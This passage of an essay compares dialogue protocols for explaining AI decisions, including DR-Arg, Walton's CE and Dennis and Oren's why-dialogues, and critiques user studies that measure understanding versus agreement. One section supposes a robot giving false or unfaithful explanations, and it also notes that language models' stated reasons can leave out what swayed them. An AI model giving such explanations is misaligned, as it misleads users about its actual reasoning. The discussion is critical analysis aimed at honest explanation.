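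The explainer first states an explanation. The explainee must then question or deny it, since a dialogue would be pointless if she accepted it at once. The explainer has the burden of proof and must answer every question and attack, while the explainee only needs to raise one doubt that it can't answer. Castagna and colleagues compare this to a criminal trial, where the prosecutor has to prove guilt and the defence only has to show reasonable doubt.

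When one side has no more questions, answers or attacks to make, it either concedes or rejects the other side's last move, and leaves. There are three results:

| Last move before leaving | Result |
|---|---|
| The explainee concedes | The explainer wins |
| The explainer concedes | The explainee wins |
| Either side rejects | A draw |

In Castagna and colleagues' example, the explainer says that it will rain soon because it is windy and dark clouds are coming. The explainee asks why, given that it is sunny and not very windy. The explainer says they heard it on the Channel 717 forecast. The explainee replies that Channel 717 is very unreliable, especially about the weather. If the explainer believes this and concedes, the explainee wins. If the explainer doesn't believe it but has nothing to add, they can reject it, and the dialogue ends in a draw.

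Castagna and colleagues call the draw a rational disagreement and model it as two conflicting sets of arguments that are both admissible. A set is admissible if its members don't attack each other and it attacks every outside argument that attacks one of them.

In a variation on the kitchen example, the robot and its owner now agree that the floor is wet and that guests are coming. The robot argues that it should skip the kitchen because it might be damaged, and the owner argues that it should clean because of the guests. Each argument is an admissible set by itself because it attacks its only attacker, but the two together are not admissible because they attack each other. If both parties ranked the guests above the robot's safety, the robot's argument would be too weak to attack the owner's and would lose. The dialogue ends in a draw because they rank the two considerations differently.

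This is a sensible model of many real disagreements. A doctor and a patient can agree on every fact about an operation and differ on whether a longer life is worth a long recovery. But the model assumes that the parties agree beforehand on the state of the world, the language and the logic, so it leaves out factual disputes such as whether the party is on, or whether the patient has anemia or leukemia. The weather example doesn't fit this assumption very well either, because the reliability of Channel 717 looks like a question of fact.

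Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer wins or draws exactly when its explanation belongs to some admissible set. An explanation that wins or draws therefore has a coherent defence, but the user may or may not have been persuaded by it. In the kitchen example, the robot's argument is admissible whether the owner concedes or leaves unconvinced.

Castagna and colleagues list four properties that a good explanation should have: it covers every aspect of the matter, selects the relevant causes, transfers understanding, and suits the person and situation. They prove in a second theorem that a dialogue has all four if the explainer wins, but the proof doesn't cover draws. So although the protocol allows for disagreement, it guarantees a good explanation only to users who concede. The proof is also weak on the property that matters most here, the transfer of understanding. It relies on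 the parties having agreed on their language and facts before the dialogue began, which is no evidence that the dialogue itself transferred anything.

The final move records whether a user who has run out of objections still disagrees, because she can either concede or reject. DR-Arg loses this information. The final move doesn't show whether she understood, since someone who got lost halfway through could concede out of politeness or reject out of irritation.

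Castagna and colleagues note that user studies have yet to be done. In *EQRbot*, Castagna, Garton and colleagues (2023) built a related chatbot to explain treatment advice to patients over the messaging service Telegram. Its argument template has the same name as the protocol, but the chatbot doesn't use the protocol's dialogue rules, so it provides no evidence about the draw.

### Looking for the disagreement

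In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022), the dialogue achieves its purpose when it finds the point where the two parties' accounts diverge. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that holds beliefs about the world and picks a plan whose conditions those beliefs satisfy. If several plans qualify, it takes the one with the highest priority. Two people who know roughly how such a program works may still expect it to do different things, because they have different ideas about its plans, its priorities or what its sensors detected.

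The dialogue starts with a question about why the agent did or didn't do something at a certain time. Questions about an action are answered with a plan, and questions about a plan with the beliefs that triggered it. A belief came either from an earlier plan or from an observation. Observations come from outside the program, so the questions stop there. They also stop if one party doesn't know of the plan or thinks another plan had priority. Each round of reasons goes back to an earlier moment, so the dialogue must eventually end.

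Dennis and Oren give the example of a robot, such as a Mars rover, that should drive to a waypoint, go on to a second location and drill for a sample, but stops at the waypoint. The human asks why it didn't make the second move at time 17, and the robot asks why it should have. The human cites the plan, which requires the robot to be at the waypoint, have the goal of moving on, and be on safe terrain. The robot agrees about the waypoint and the goal. The human believes the terrain has been safe since time 6, but the robot says it has been unsafe since time 15. When the human asks why, the robot replies that it perceived this at time 15, which ends the dialogue.

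Dennis and Oren don't require either party to concede anything, and they deliberately leave out what the parties do with their beliefs after the dialogue. They prove that if two parties expected different actions, there is always a dialogue that leads to an unknown plan, a difference in priority or an observation. To find that dialogue, the parties should never accept a statement they disagree with and should always ask why about it, which is almost the reverse of a persuasion protocol.

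The robot has the final say on what it perceived, but it can still be wrong about the terrain. Its sensor might be faulty, and the human might have a photograph showing firm ground. She learns from the dialogue that the robot stopped because it detected unsafe terrain, so she knows she needs to check whether the terrain was in fact unsafe. In the original kitchen example, a dialogue of this kind would probably arrive at whether anyone had been in the kitchen that day, which she and the robot could settle much faster than the general question of whether the kitchen should be cleaned.

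One of the two sample dialogues shows a gap in the design, because it ends before the human learns where the two sides disagree. A robot is inspecting a site, perhaps a nuclear waste store, where both the walls and the barrels are due for inspection. The human asks why it didn't inspect the wall. Both sides name the plan they had in mind, and the human adds that the wall inspection has priority. The robot's program gives the two plans equal priority, so the robot can now identify the disagreement, but the dialogue ends before it tells the human. The proofs guarantee only that at least one party will be able to identify the disagreement, and here that is the robot, which didn't ask for an explanation. Dennis and Oren say that passing the information on is easy, and a system for real users would certainly have to do it.

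The "human" in both examples was a second program. Dennis and Oren chose the two dialogues from many because they made intuitive sense, while many others contained seemingly redundant digressions. They assume that each party applies the program's rules without error and forgets nothing, which would be hard for a person reading a list of plans and time points. A dialogue is guaranteed to find only one disagreement, so a user with several mistaken ideas about the robot may have to repeat the procedure for each.

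### How people end explanations

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) started from transcripts, whereas all the protocols so far started from an idea of how an explanation ought to go. They collected 398 explanation dialogues of six types from journalists' interviews, Reddit question-and-answer sessions, supreme court hearings and conversations with chatbots. They labelled each piece by hand, with labels such as why-question, explanation and counterargument, and built a model from the patterns they found.

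In all of the six types except Reddit, the dialogues most often ended with an explanation, and next most often with an acknowledgement by the explainer. People had often signalled earlier that they were following, but they rarely ended by saying explicitly that they had understood. None of the dialogues included an examination of the kind Walton proposed. In the model that Madumal and colleagues derived, it is enough for the explainee to affirm an explanation, and there is no separate test of whether it succeeded.

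The method contributed to this result. Madumal and colleagues counted a dialogue as finished when somebody asked a question on a new topic. A journalist or judge with a list of questions moves to the next one as soon as an answer is complete, and is also asking on behalf of an audience or a court. A doctor who has to act on a diagnosis has more reason to say that she still doesn't understand.

Arguments were common in the conversations between people, except on Reddit, and the model allows any number of them in an explanation dialogue. An argument can end with one side affirming the other's point, or with a counterargument that leaves the disagreement unresolved, as often happens in ordinary talk. The conversations with chatbots, which date from 2019 or earlier, contained hardly any arguments, perhaps because people saw little point in arguing with the chatbots of the time.

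Madumal and colleagues then tested the model with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which players compete to build railway routes between cities. A software agent predicted the opponent's plans from his moves and gaze, and explained its predictions to the player in a chat window. In one exchange, the agent predicted that the opponent would extend a path from Pittsburgh to Houston because he had repeatedly looked at it. The player wrote that the opponent was going to El Paso. The agent agreed that the opponent was now looking at El Paso, and the dialogue ended with the agent accepting the player's view.

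Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the model. In the other five, players started an argument before finishing the exchange already under way. The figure is high partly by design, because a researcher secretly wrote the agent's half of each conversation and had instructions to follow the model. The study does suggest that people follow such a protocol without being taught it, but it didn't test what the players had understood.

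### Exchanges and open conversation

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) treats an interactive explanation as the resolution of a conflict. A machine makes a recommendation, for instance from aggregated reviews, and then it and the human share their reasoning about it. Toni also worked on DR-Arg, which defines the task differently. If an explanation resolves a conflict, then a user who understands the recommendation but still rejects it leaves the conflict unresolved. Either side could give way, though, so the machine might change its recommendation instead. Rago, Li and Toni tested their framework in simulations.

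A large language model can discuss its answers without a fixed list of moves. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using this ability to help people understand the model. Interpretability research usually inspects a model's inner workings. In agentic interpretability, the model works out what the user knows over a conversation of many turns, and uses this to help her understand it better. They hope people could also learn concepts this way that a model has and humans don't yet.

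This aim is closer to understanding than to persuasion. A user who can predict what a model will say about a case, and explain why, understands the model well even if she thinks it is wrong. But the approach needs a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work in which the model might be deceptive, partly because it trades some completeness for interaction. A model with information about its user's beliefs can also more easily tell her something she will find convincing.

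Success is harder to establish in such a conversation than in a formal protocol like DR-Arg, where it is at least possible to check which statements the explainer has made. Kim and colleagues describe the method as "human-entangled-in-the-loop" because the human's responses are an integral part of it, so researchers can't evaluate it separately from the person using it.

The table compares the protocols that have definite rules for ending, with DR-Arg in the last row.

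| Protocol | Closing move | Test of success | Can disagreement remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (Prakken; Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud) | One party concedes, accepts or retracts | The other party accepts the claim | Only if the persuader fails |
| CE, by Walton | The user signals understanding, which an examination can test | Understanding has passed to the user | Not about the topic, but the topic can be just that the system reached its conclusion |
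| Extended CE, by Arioua and Croitoru | The user signals that she understands the topic, or the explainer admits it can't explain it | Nothing is left on the list of what she hasn't understood | As in CE, but losing an argument over a reason can count against the explainer |
| Explanation–Question–Response, by Castagna and colleagues | One side concedes or rejects, then leaves | The explainer wins if the user concedes | Yes, as a draw |
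| Why-dialogue, by Dennis and Oren | One side reports an unknown plan, a difference in priority or an observation | At least one party can tell where they differ | Yes, and finding it is the aim |
| Model from transcripts, by Madumal and colleagues | An explanation or an acknowledgement; in an argument, also a counterargument | None | Yes |
| DR-Arg, by Vasileiou and colleagues | "Understand", when no other move is left | What the user asked about follows once she adds the explainer's premises | Yes, but the closing move doesn't record it |

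## Representing understanding without belief

DR-Arg's closing move doesn't record whether the user still disagrees. The user's knowledge base might show this, since she draws her objections from it. But the test for success revises that knowledge base, and in the kitchen example it removes the statements that the owner's objections are based on.

### Updating the owner's knowledge base

During the dialogue, the owner asked about two statements, that the robot should skip the kitchen (c) and that the party is off (d). Vasileiou and colleagues add the robot's arguments to her knowledge base one at a time, starting with the latest, until both statements follow from it.

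| Robot's argument | Premises added | Her statement removed | Reason for removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has been in the kitchen, so the party is off | f, f→d | None | |
| The party is off, so no guests are coming | d, d→¬e | e | The robot's premises entail ¬e |
| The floor is wet and the robot can't drive on wet floors, so it should skip the kitchen | a, b, a∧b→c | g∧a→¬f | With g and a, it entails ¬f |

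The paper removes g∧a→¬f in the first step, although it doesn't conflict with anything until a is added in the third, but the result is the same either way. The owner ends up with nine statements, the robot's seven and two of her own. She has lost e, her reason for wanting the kitchen cleaned, and g∧a→¬f, her evidence that someone had been in there, although she withdrew neither during the dialogue.

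Removing g∧a→¬f leaves the owner believing that the floor gets wet only when someone is in the kitchen (g), that the floor is wet (a), and that nobody has been in the kitchen all day (f). She has lost only the rule that would let her notice that these beliefs conflict. The contradiction is gone in propositional logic, where the letters have no meaning, but a person would still see it. Removing g instead would also have restored consistency, and the definition of the update allows either, because it requires only a minimal set of deletions.

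### The similarity score

Vasileiou and colleagues approximate the user's understanding by the similarity between the two knowledge bases. They use a weighted version of the Sørensen–Dice index, which ecologists devised to compare the species found in two places:

Σ = α · 2|K_E ∩ K_R| / (|K_E| + |K_R|) + (1 − α) · 2|C_E ∩ C_R| / (|C_E| + |C_R|)

K_E and K_R are the knowledge bases of the explainee and the explainer, and C_E and C_R are the sets of conclusions that follow from them. Each fraction is 0 if its two sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The weight α, which is 0.5 here, determines how much the statements count relative to their conclusions.

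Before the dialogue, the owner and the robot share no statements and no conclusions, so the score is 0. After the update, she has nine statements and the robot has seven, all of which she shares, so the first fraction is 14/16. The second fraction counts only single letters and their negations. The robot's knowledge base entails six of these (a, b, c, d, f and ¬e). Hers entails the same six and g, so the fraction is 12/13. The score is 0.5 · 14/16 + 0.5 · 12/13, or about 0.90.

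Suppose the robot had given her only its argument for c, and she had dropped e to accommodate it. She could then derive c, which she first asked about, but would still think that someone had been in the kitchen. The same arithmetic gives 0.5 · 6/13 + 0.5 · 8/12, or about 0.56. Part of the difference from 0.90 comes from facts about the party she never heard, and part from an opinion she kept. Whether that opinion should lower a score for understanding depends on what her knowledge base is supposed to contain.

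### Beliefs about the kitchen or about the robot

If the user's knowledge base contains her beliefs about the kitchen, the update describes a change of mind, from believing that the robot should clean the room to believing that it should skip it. A persuasion protocol could use the same test. The persuader would succeed if the other party's beliefs entailed the claim after she revised them to fit the persuader's premises. The test would favor the persuader, because it assumes that the other party gives way wherever the two conflict. Some of the wording in the 2023 draft encourages this reading. Under the draft's definition, a user whose knowledge base entails the opposite of a decision does not understand the decision, and the goal of the dialogue is for her knowledge base to entail it.

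Vasileiou and colleagues can argue in their defence that the explainee's knowledge base holds her approximation of what the explainer knows. Their user study involves Roomie, a household robot that is disconnected from the internet, and the aim is for the user to understand why Roomie thinks it is disconnected, whether or not it really is. On this reading, removing e from the owner's knowledge base means only that she no longer thinks the robot expects guests. She may still expect them herself. The score of 0.90 then measures how accurately she understands what the robot believes, not whether she has been persuaded to agree.

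This reading fits the update and the score, but not the objections. Under the protocol, the user builds her refutations from her knowledge base and the explainer's earlier arguments. At move 3, the owner objects that guests are coming. If her knowledge base represents what the robot believes, she must mean something like "I thought you knew that guests were coming", which is a reasonable reply to a robot that is behaving oddly. By move 7, however, the robot has told her that nobody has been in the kitchen. If she were only trying to work out what the robot believes, she would add this to her knowledge base and have nothing to refute. She objects because she thinks the robot is wrong about the kitchen, so the statements she uses must be her own beliefs.

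The owner's single knowledge base therefore has to hold both what she thinks and what she thinks the robot thinks. It can't do this once the two differ, because it has to be consistent and its statements aren't labelled as hers or the robot's. Her commitment store still contains her objections, but neither the success test nor the similarity score uses it. After the update, her knowledge base is the same whether or not she has changed her mind about the guests.

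### A reconstruction with two stores

One way to repair this is to give the user two sets of statements. The following version is a reconstruction and not part of DR-Arg. Let M be her model of the explainer and B her own beliefs about the matter. The rules change as follows:

- The explainer's premises go into M, and any deletions needed to keep M consistent come from M.
- B changes only when the user decides to change it.
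- She asks about premises that don't follow from M, and draws her objections from B and the explainer's earlier arguments.
- The explanation succeeds when M contains an argument for c whose premises don't include c itself. Without that last condition, she would count as understanding the decision as soon as the robot announced it.
- She may then close the dialogue even if she has objections left, and say separately whether she agrees.

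In the kitchen dialogue, M starts empty and ends with the robot's seven statements, so it entails c. B still contains e, e→¬c, g and g∧a→¬f, and gains a because the owner used the robot's report of the wet floor in her last objection. B entails ¬c. Each set is consistent, but their union is not. The similarity between M and the robot's knowledge base is 1, which means the owner understands the robot perfectly. The similarity between B and the robot's knowledge base is only 0.5 · 2/12 + 0.5 · 2/11, or about 0.17, because she agrees with the robot about very little.

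| | B entails c | B doesn't entail c |
|---|---|---|
| **M contains an argument for c** | She understands the decision and agrees with it | She understands it and doesn't agree |
| **M contains no argument for c** | She agrees for a reason of her own, perhaps because a baby is asleep next door | She neither understands nor agrees |

A persuasion protocol would aim for the left-hand column and an explanation protocol for the top row. With a single knowledge base, the two goals look the same.

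People already do this kind of separate bookkeeping. Jurors, for instance, have to disregard evidence that the judge rules inadmissible, even if they find it convincing. Elgin (2020) notes in *Replies* that a juror can be justified in believing that a defendant is guilty and still in good conscience acquit him on the evidence admitted in court. She doesn't think trials are a good guide to what people should accept when they only want to learn about the world, but a juror who can do this has something like an M and a B.

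The repair would make the system harder to design. DR-Arg's explainer already can't access the user's knowledge base, and the new version would add a second one that it can't access. The system would have to find out both what the user takes its reasons to be and what she thinks of them.

### Treating a statement as given

The reconstruction assumes that people can gain understanding by reasoning from statements they don't believe. Many philosophers have held that understanding is a kind of knowledge, which would make belief necessary. Dellsén disagrees in *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, using the philosopher L. J. Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. To believe a statement is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context. A defence attorney can accept her client's innocence in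 her legal work without feeling that he is innocent. She hasn't been persuaded of anything, so acceptance is a weaker attitude than taking on a conclusion as one's own.

Dellsén's main example is Carrie, a physicist in a world where string theory is true. She is a leading expert on the theory and uses it to explain physical phenomena as well as any believer could, but she has doubts about its methods and doesn't feel that it is even approximately true. Dellsén thinks she clearly understands the structure of her world. He adds that she would understand it even if she believed string theory was false, as long as she kept using it in her explanations.

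Another of Dellsén's cases is closer to that of a user who doesn't trust an AI system. Bernie, a retired mechanic, has read in the newspaper that a con man is coming to town and that nobody should believe a word he says. The con man's car breaks down outside Bernie's house, and Bernie correctly works out from the man's description of how the car behaved that the timing belt has broken. Bernie has no good reason to believe the description. But Dellsén argues that if Bernie treats it as given for the purpose of the diagnosis, he understands what is wrong with the car.

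These cases only partly support the idea of M, because Dellsén still requires the statements to be at least approximately true. Carrie understands her world because string theory happens to be right about it, and Bernie understands the car because the con man happened to describe it accurately. If the kitchen floor is actually dry, the robot's argument can't help its owner understand why the kitchen should be skipped. It can still help her understand why the robot skipped it, provided the robot registered the floor as wet. Similarly, a historian of chemistry can understand how the phlogiston theory accounted for fire, even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

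Park's *Understanding without Justification and Belief?* (2018) raises six objections to Dellsén, two of which bear on explanations of AI. One is that if understanding doesn't involve belief, people can't infer any claim about the world from what they understand. The other is that it leads to Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting something while denying that one believes it, as in "it's raining, but I don't believe it is". A robot's owner would sound just as odd if she said "the kitchen should be skipped because the floor is wet, but I don't believe it should be skipped". But there is nothing odd about her saying that the robot skipped the kitchen because it registered a wet floor, and that it was wrong to. She believes what she says about the robot, and she can infer from it, for example, what the robot will do the next time its sensor reports a wet floor.

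The user of an AI system is therefore in an easier position than Carrie. To understand why the system reached its conclusion, the user needs true beliefs about the system but need not hold any particular belief about the conclusion. Dellsén's more controversial claim matters only if the explanation is also supposed to help the user understand the kitchen or the patient.

### Being able to use the reasoning

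Even with two stores, entailment is a weak test of understanding. A knowledge base entails everything that follows from it, but a person can have all the premises of an argument in her head and never put them together. The philosopher Alison Hills has a more demanding standard, which Bodlović and colleagues apply to a doctor and a diagnostic AI. For Hills, grasping an inference means having it under "cognitive control", which includes being able to draw the right conclusions in similar cases and to say what would follow if the facts were different.

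The kitchen dialogue shows why this is worth asking for. Suppose someone asks the owner whether the robot would have cleaned the kitchen if it had known that guests were coming. After arguing with the robot mostly about the party, she might well say yes. But the robot decided to skip the kitchen because the floor was wet and it can't drive on wet floors. Nothing in its knowledge base connects guests with cleaning; the owner introduced the rule that it shouldn't skip the kitchen if guests are coming. The robot brought up the cancelled party only to answer her objection, so it was arguing for its decision, not explaining how it had made it. If she had M under cognitive control, she could tell the robot's argument from its explanation and would answer that it would have skipped the kitchen anyway.

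The similarity score doesn't make this distinction. It rises both when she learns that the robot thinks the party is off and when she learns about the floor, although only the floor was relevant to the decision.

Bodlović and colleagues doubt that a doctor usually needs this much. If the patient has never used drugs, it doesn't help to know whether the diagnosis would be different for a former addict. They allow that some variations matter more. A doctor who can't say what difference it would make if her patient had no fever may be unable to judge what the fever means. This is a good reason to choose the questions carefully, but a doctor who disagrees with the AI can also ask which findings would have changed its answer, to learn whether it relied on the one she distrusts.

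### Explanations that give the wrong reasons

M can be clear, consistent and easy to use but still misdescribe the system. DR-Arg and model reconciliation guard against this by restricting the explainer to what it knows. If a designer dropped that restriction, a false explanation could count as successful as easily as a true one.

Suppose the robot tells its owner that it cleaned the kitchen this morning and that it should skip any room it has cleaned that day. Even if it did not clean the kitchen, c follows once she adds both statements to her knowledge base. The false explanation is also shorter than the true one, which needs three premises. Fetch, the robot that has to tuck in its arm before it drives, could likewise say falsely that the building's safety rules require this. Its plan would then look optimal to the user, who would never learn that the robot might topple over.

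A designer might be tempted to use such falsehoods when the truth is long or unwelcome, sometimes without bad intentions. The owner is satisfied, and the robot stays off the wet floor. But she will now expect it to clean the kitchen tomorrow even if the floor is wet, and she has no reason to mop the floor today. If M contains only the two invented statements, its similarity to the robot's knowledge base is about 0.13, which is low enough to reveal the lie. But only someone who can inspect the robot's knowledge base can calculate this score, and such a user would hardly need the explanation.

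It would be too strict to forbid every statement that isn't literally true. Elgin agrees with Dellsén that understanding depends on acceptance in Cohen's sense, not on belief, and she defends the use of "felicitous falsehoods". Scientists know that the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is a simplification, but they are entitled to use it to understand how gases behave wherever its divergence from the truth makes no difference. As the title of her book *True Enough* suggests, a statement has to be true enough for the purpose. But Elgin also thinks people should know what kind of statement they are using, since accepting something as true is different from accepting it as a useful falsehood. When a robot says "I can't drive on wet floors", that may be true enough even if it can cross a slightly damp one. The invented cleaning is not true enough, because the owner takes it for a fact and makes wrong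 predictions from it.

True statements can also mislead. Vasileiou and colleagues give an example of a knowledge base from which the same conclusion follows in two ways. The kitchen robot would be in a similar position if its knowledge base also contained the facts that the dishwasher was leaking and that a leaking dishwasher makes the floor wet. It could then argue from the wet floor directly or start with the leak. DR-Arg chooses the argument with the fewest premises, so the robot would mention only the wet floor, and the owner would not find out about the leak. If the robot's software had actually reached the decision by way of the leak, this explanation would be true, valid and drawn from the robot's own knowledge base, but not entirely faithful.

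A system that reasons in logic can avoid this by saving the derivation it used and explaining that one. This is harder with large language models, which don't come with a list of premises and a record of which ones led to the answer. The experiments on stereotypes that Berman cites show that a model's stated reasons can leave out something that swayed its answer. A user who takes those reasons at face value may build an M that entails the answer and lets her retrace every step, even though the model reached it some other way.

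Vasileiou and colleagues suggest using language models to put DR-Arg's formal arguments into ordinary language. This seems safer than having the language model do the reasoning too, because the formal argument remains available for a program or a person to compare with the wording. When the model does both, an ordinary user's main check is to change the input. An applicant refused a loan, supposedly because of her income, could submit the same application with a different address. If the answer changes and the stated reason doesn't mention where she lives, the explanation was at best incomplete. If the answer stays the same, she has ruled out her address in this one case, but not the many other factors she didn't think to change.

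## Measuring understanding separately from agreement

Nobody can list everything a person believes, so the similarity score between knowledge bases works only for simulated users. With real people, researchers have to infer understanding from answers, predictions, ratings and decisions. These can also reflect other things, such as what the person already knew or whether she likes the system. A study that compares explanation with persuasion has to be especially careful to separate understanding from agreement, because if a score rises with both, researchers can't tell which one the system has achieved.

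### Questions, predictions and ratings

The most direct method is to ask comprehension questions. A researcher might ask the kitchen robot's owner why the robot skipped the kitchen and offer her four answers. If she picks the wet floor, she may have understood the explanation, or she may have remembered the words "wet floor", seen the puddle herself, or guessed. The wording matters too, because an owner who understood the robot's reason but rejects it would be marked wrong if the question were why the kitchen should be skipped instead of why the robot skipped it.

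Another method is to ask the user to predict what the system will decide in new cases. A doctor could predict the AI's diagnoses for ten new patients, which she can't do by remembering phrases from the explanation. But if the AI is usually right, a good doctor can predict most of its diagnoses by making her own, without knowing how it works. The most informative cases are those the AI gets wrong, because someone who predicts a particular mistake has probably understood what causes it.

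Researchers can also change one detail of the input and ask people whether the output would change. These questions come closest to testing what Hills calls cognitive control, but people can answer many of them using common sense. Most people would guess that a higher income helps a loan application, whatever the explanation said.

The easiest method is to ask people how well they understood an explanation or how satisfied they are with it. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), for example, participants took a test and then used a seven-point scale to rate statements, including one that the agent's explanations had helped them understand the scenarios. These ratings measure whether people feel they understand, and a fluent but false explanation can also produce that feeling. A user may also rate an explanation highly because she likes the conclusion, or poorly because the system refused her loan.

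In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguished descriptive explanations, which represent the model as accurately as possible, from persuasive ones, which suit the way people think and what they prefer. She warned that researchers who judge explanations by people's reactions and keep improving whatever scores best may end up favoring persuasive explanations over accurate ones. *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, showed how easily this could happen, as participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

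The warning applies to language models too. According to *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024), researchers often interpret free-text explanations as persuasive in Herman's sense, because these explanations are meant to be plausible.

### Two shares behind the agreement rate

Many studies also report how often users agree with the AI. This doesn't measure understanding, and it isn't a good measure of sensible agreement either, because it counts accepting a right answer and accepting a wrong one in the same way. Two quantities separate them:

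- **a** is the share of the AI's correct answers that users accept;
- **r** is the share of its wrong answers that users reject.

Suppose an AI gives a doctor 100 diagnoses, of which 90 are right:

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| AI is wrong | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The doctor agrees with the AI 97% of the time. Her a is 88/90, or about 0.98, but her r is only 1/10, or 0.10, so she catches one mistake in ten. A colleague who accepts 83 of the right diagnoses and 2 of the wrong ones agrees with the AI only 85% of the time. Her a is slightly lower, at 0.92, but her r is 0.80. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then

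agreement rate = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − r).

When p is 0.9, r affects only a tenth of the cases, so the agreement rate says very little about it.

Averages from real studies can also hide how well people tell right advice from wrong. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was 70% accurate. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 84.7% of the time and were right 64.5% of the time. Each application had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected wrong advice gave the right answer. These figures imply that, on average, people accepted right advice about 85% of the time (a) and rejected wrong advice about 16% of the time (r). They therefore accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice.

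These averages cover five groups, one of which saw no explanations, so they don't show what effect explanations had. Some of the agreement also had nothing to do with the advice, because people had already made the same choice alone. The researchers therefore also counted how often people who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. They did so about 52% of the time. Two further measures are similar to a and r but cover only cases of initial disagreement: how often people switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

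Even r does not measure understanding, because a doctor who knows the disease well can reject a wrong diagnosis without knowing how the AI reached it.

The loan study also shows how a measure of understanding can partly measure agreement. The researchers asked participants which three features had most influenced their own decision, and compared these with the features that had most influenced the AI. They called the match "objective feature understanding". But a participant might know that the AI relied on credit history and still give more weight to the applicant's income. She would get a low score for understanding because she weighs the evidence differently.

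### The DR-Arg user study

Vasileiou and colleagues tested DR-Arg on people with a story about a household robot called Roomie. In the story, you have bought Roomie, left it in its box for a month, and then plugged everything in, but a red icon reads "DISCONNECTED". The app shows "connected", the cable is secure, and a flashing light next to the internet port suggests that the port is in use. Participants began by asking Roomie why it was disconnected.

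The researchers recruited 100 people on Prolific, a platform for online studies, and 97 finished. All had at least an undergraduate education. One group received a single message, which a model reconciliation program had computed on the assumption that they knew the material in the introduction. The other group could respond to Roomie by choosing from four questions, each a counterargument to something Roomie had said, and could stop whenever they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice comprehension questions, with a bonus for correct answers, and rated three statements about their satisfaction.

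| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, everyone | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, stopped after one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The dialogue group did significantly better on both scores. The gap in comprehension is very large, but much of it comes from the other group's unusually low score of 0.30. Each question had four options, so guessing would have given an average of 1.0, or 49 right answers across the group's 49 people. They gave about 15, so something must have drawn them to the wrong options.

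The introduction is the likely cause. One question was why the light was flashing. The right answer was that the battery was low, but participants could also choose the explanation suggested in the introduction, that the port was in use. Another question was why the app said that Roomie was connected. The right answer was that the app was outdated, but another option was that Roomie really was connected. The single message evidently didn't correct these impressions. If it left out the low battery and the outdated app, the people who read it had no way to know the answers, and the study mostly compared people who had received the facts with people who hadn't. One long message containing everything Roomie could say would have been a fairer comparison.

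The split by number of questions is also hard to interpret, because participants chose when to stop. People who asked more may have been more curious or patient from the start. Vasileiou and colleagues say that even a single interaction was more informative than the single message. The 11 people who stopped after one question did score higher, but their average of 1.18 is close to what guessing would give.

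The satisfaction score has a smaller problem. It averages participants' ratings of three statements: that Roomie's explanations were easy to understand, that the participant understood all the issues, and that she would have liked to ask more questions. Someone who agrees with the last statement is probably less satisfied, so those ratings have to be reversed before averaging. Vasileiou and colleagues don't report whether they did this.

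The study supports dialogue over a single message, but it doesn't test the goal of understanding against the goal of persuasion. No group met an explainer that was trying to persuade, and nobody asked participants whether they agreed with Roomie. The comprehension questions were also scored as if Roomie's account were true. For example, the right answer to "Why did Roomie not have an internet connection?" was a hardware lock. A participant who followed Roomie's reasoning but still blamed the wifi had to give an answer she thought was false or lose the point. A perfect score could therefore come from someone who understood Roomie or from someone who simply believed it. Asking participants what reason Roomie had given, and then whether they believed it, would have separated the two.

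### Dialogue compared with a full report

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) made the fairer comparison by giving two groups access to the same explanations of a model that predicts from a few personal attributes whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group read all the explanations in a report. The other chose questions from a list and got the answers one by one in a chat window.

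The study had three phases. Participants first judged ten people's incomes without help, to show how well they could do by intuition alone. Then they saw the model's predictions and explanations for ten other cases, each followed by a slightly changed case whose outcome they had to predict. Finally, they saw the first ten people again and had to say what the model would predict for each.

The groups did not differ significantly in intuition at the start, but the dialogue group predicted the model better at the end (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time. This moderate advantage is much more believable than the ninefold difference in the Roomie study.

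Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that relied on those ratings would have missed the effect. Ratings of different kinds of explanation were misleading too. People who asked more about particular attributes, such as what would happen if one of them changed, tended to understand the model better (correlation r = 0.51). But both the best and the worst performers rated explanations of such changes as the least useful kind.

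The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people who took part. To screen out inattentive participants, Mindlin and colleagues excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers by "work-life balance", an attribute with random values that the explanations always listed as least important. But a person could have paid attention and still misunderstood the model, and a study of understanding should include that failure in its results.

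Predicting the model's output is at least fairly independent of agreeing with it. A participant who thinks the model gives too much weight to investments can still predict its output perfectly. Mindlin and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinion of the model, so their results show that dialogue improved understanding, but not whether it made people more inclined to believe the model.

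### Acceptance without a test of understanding

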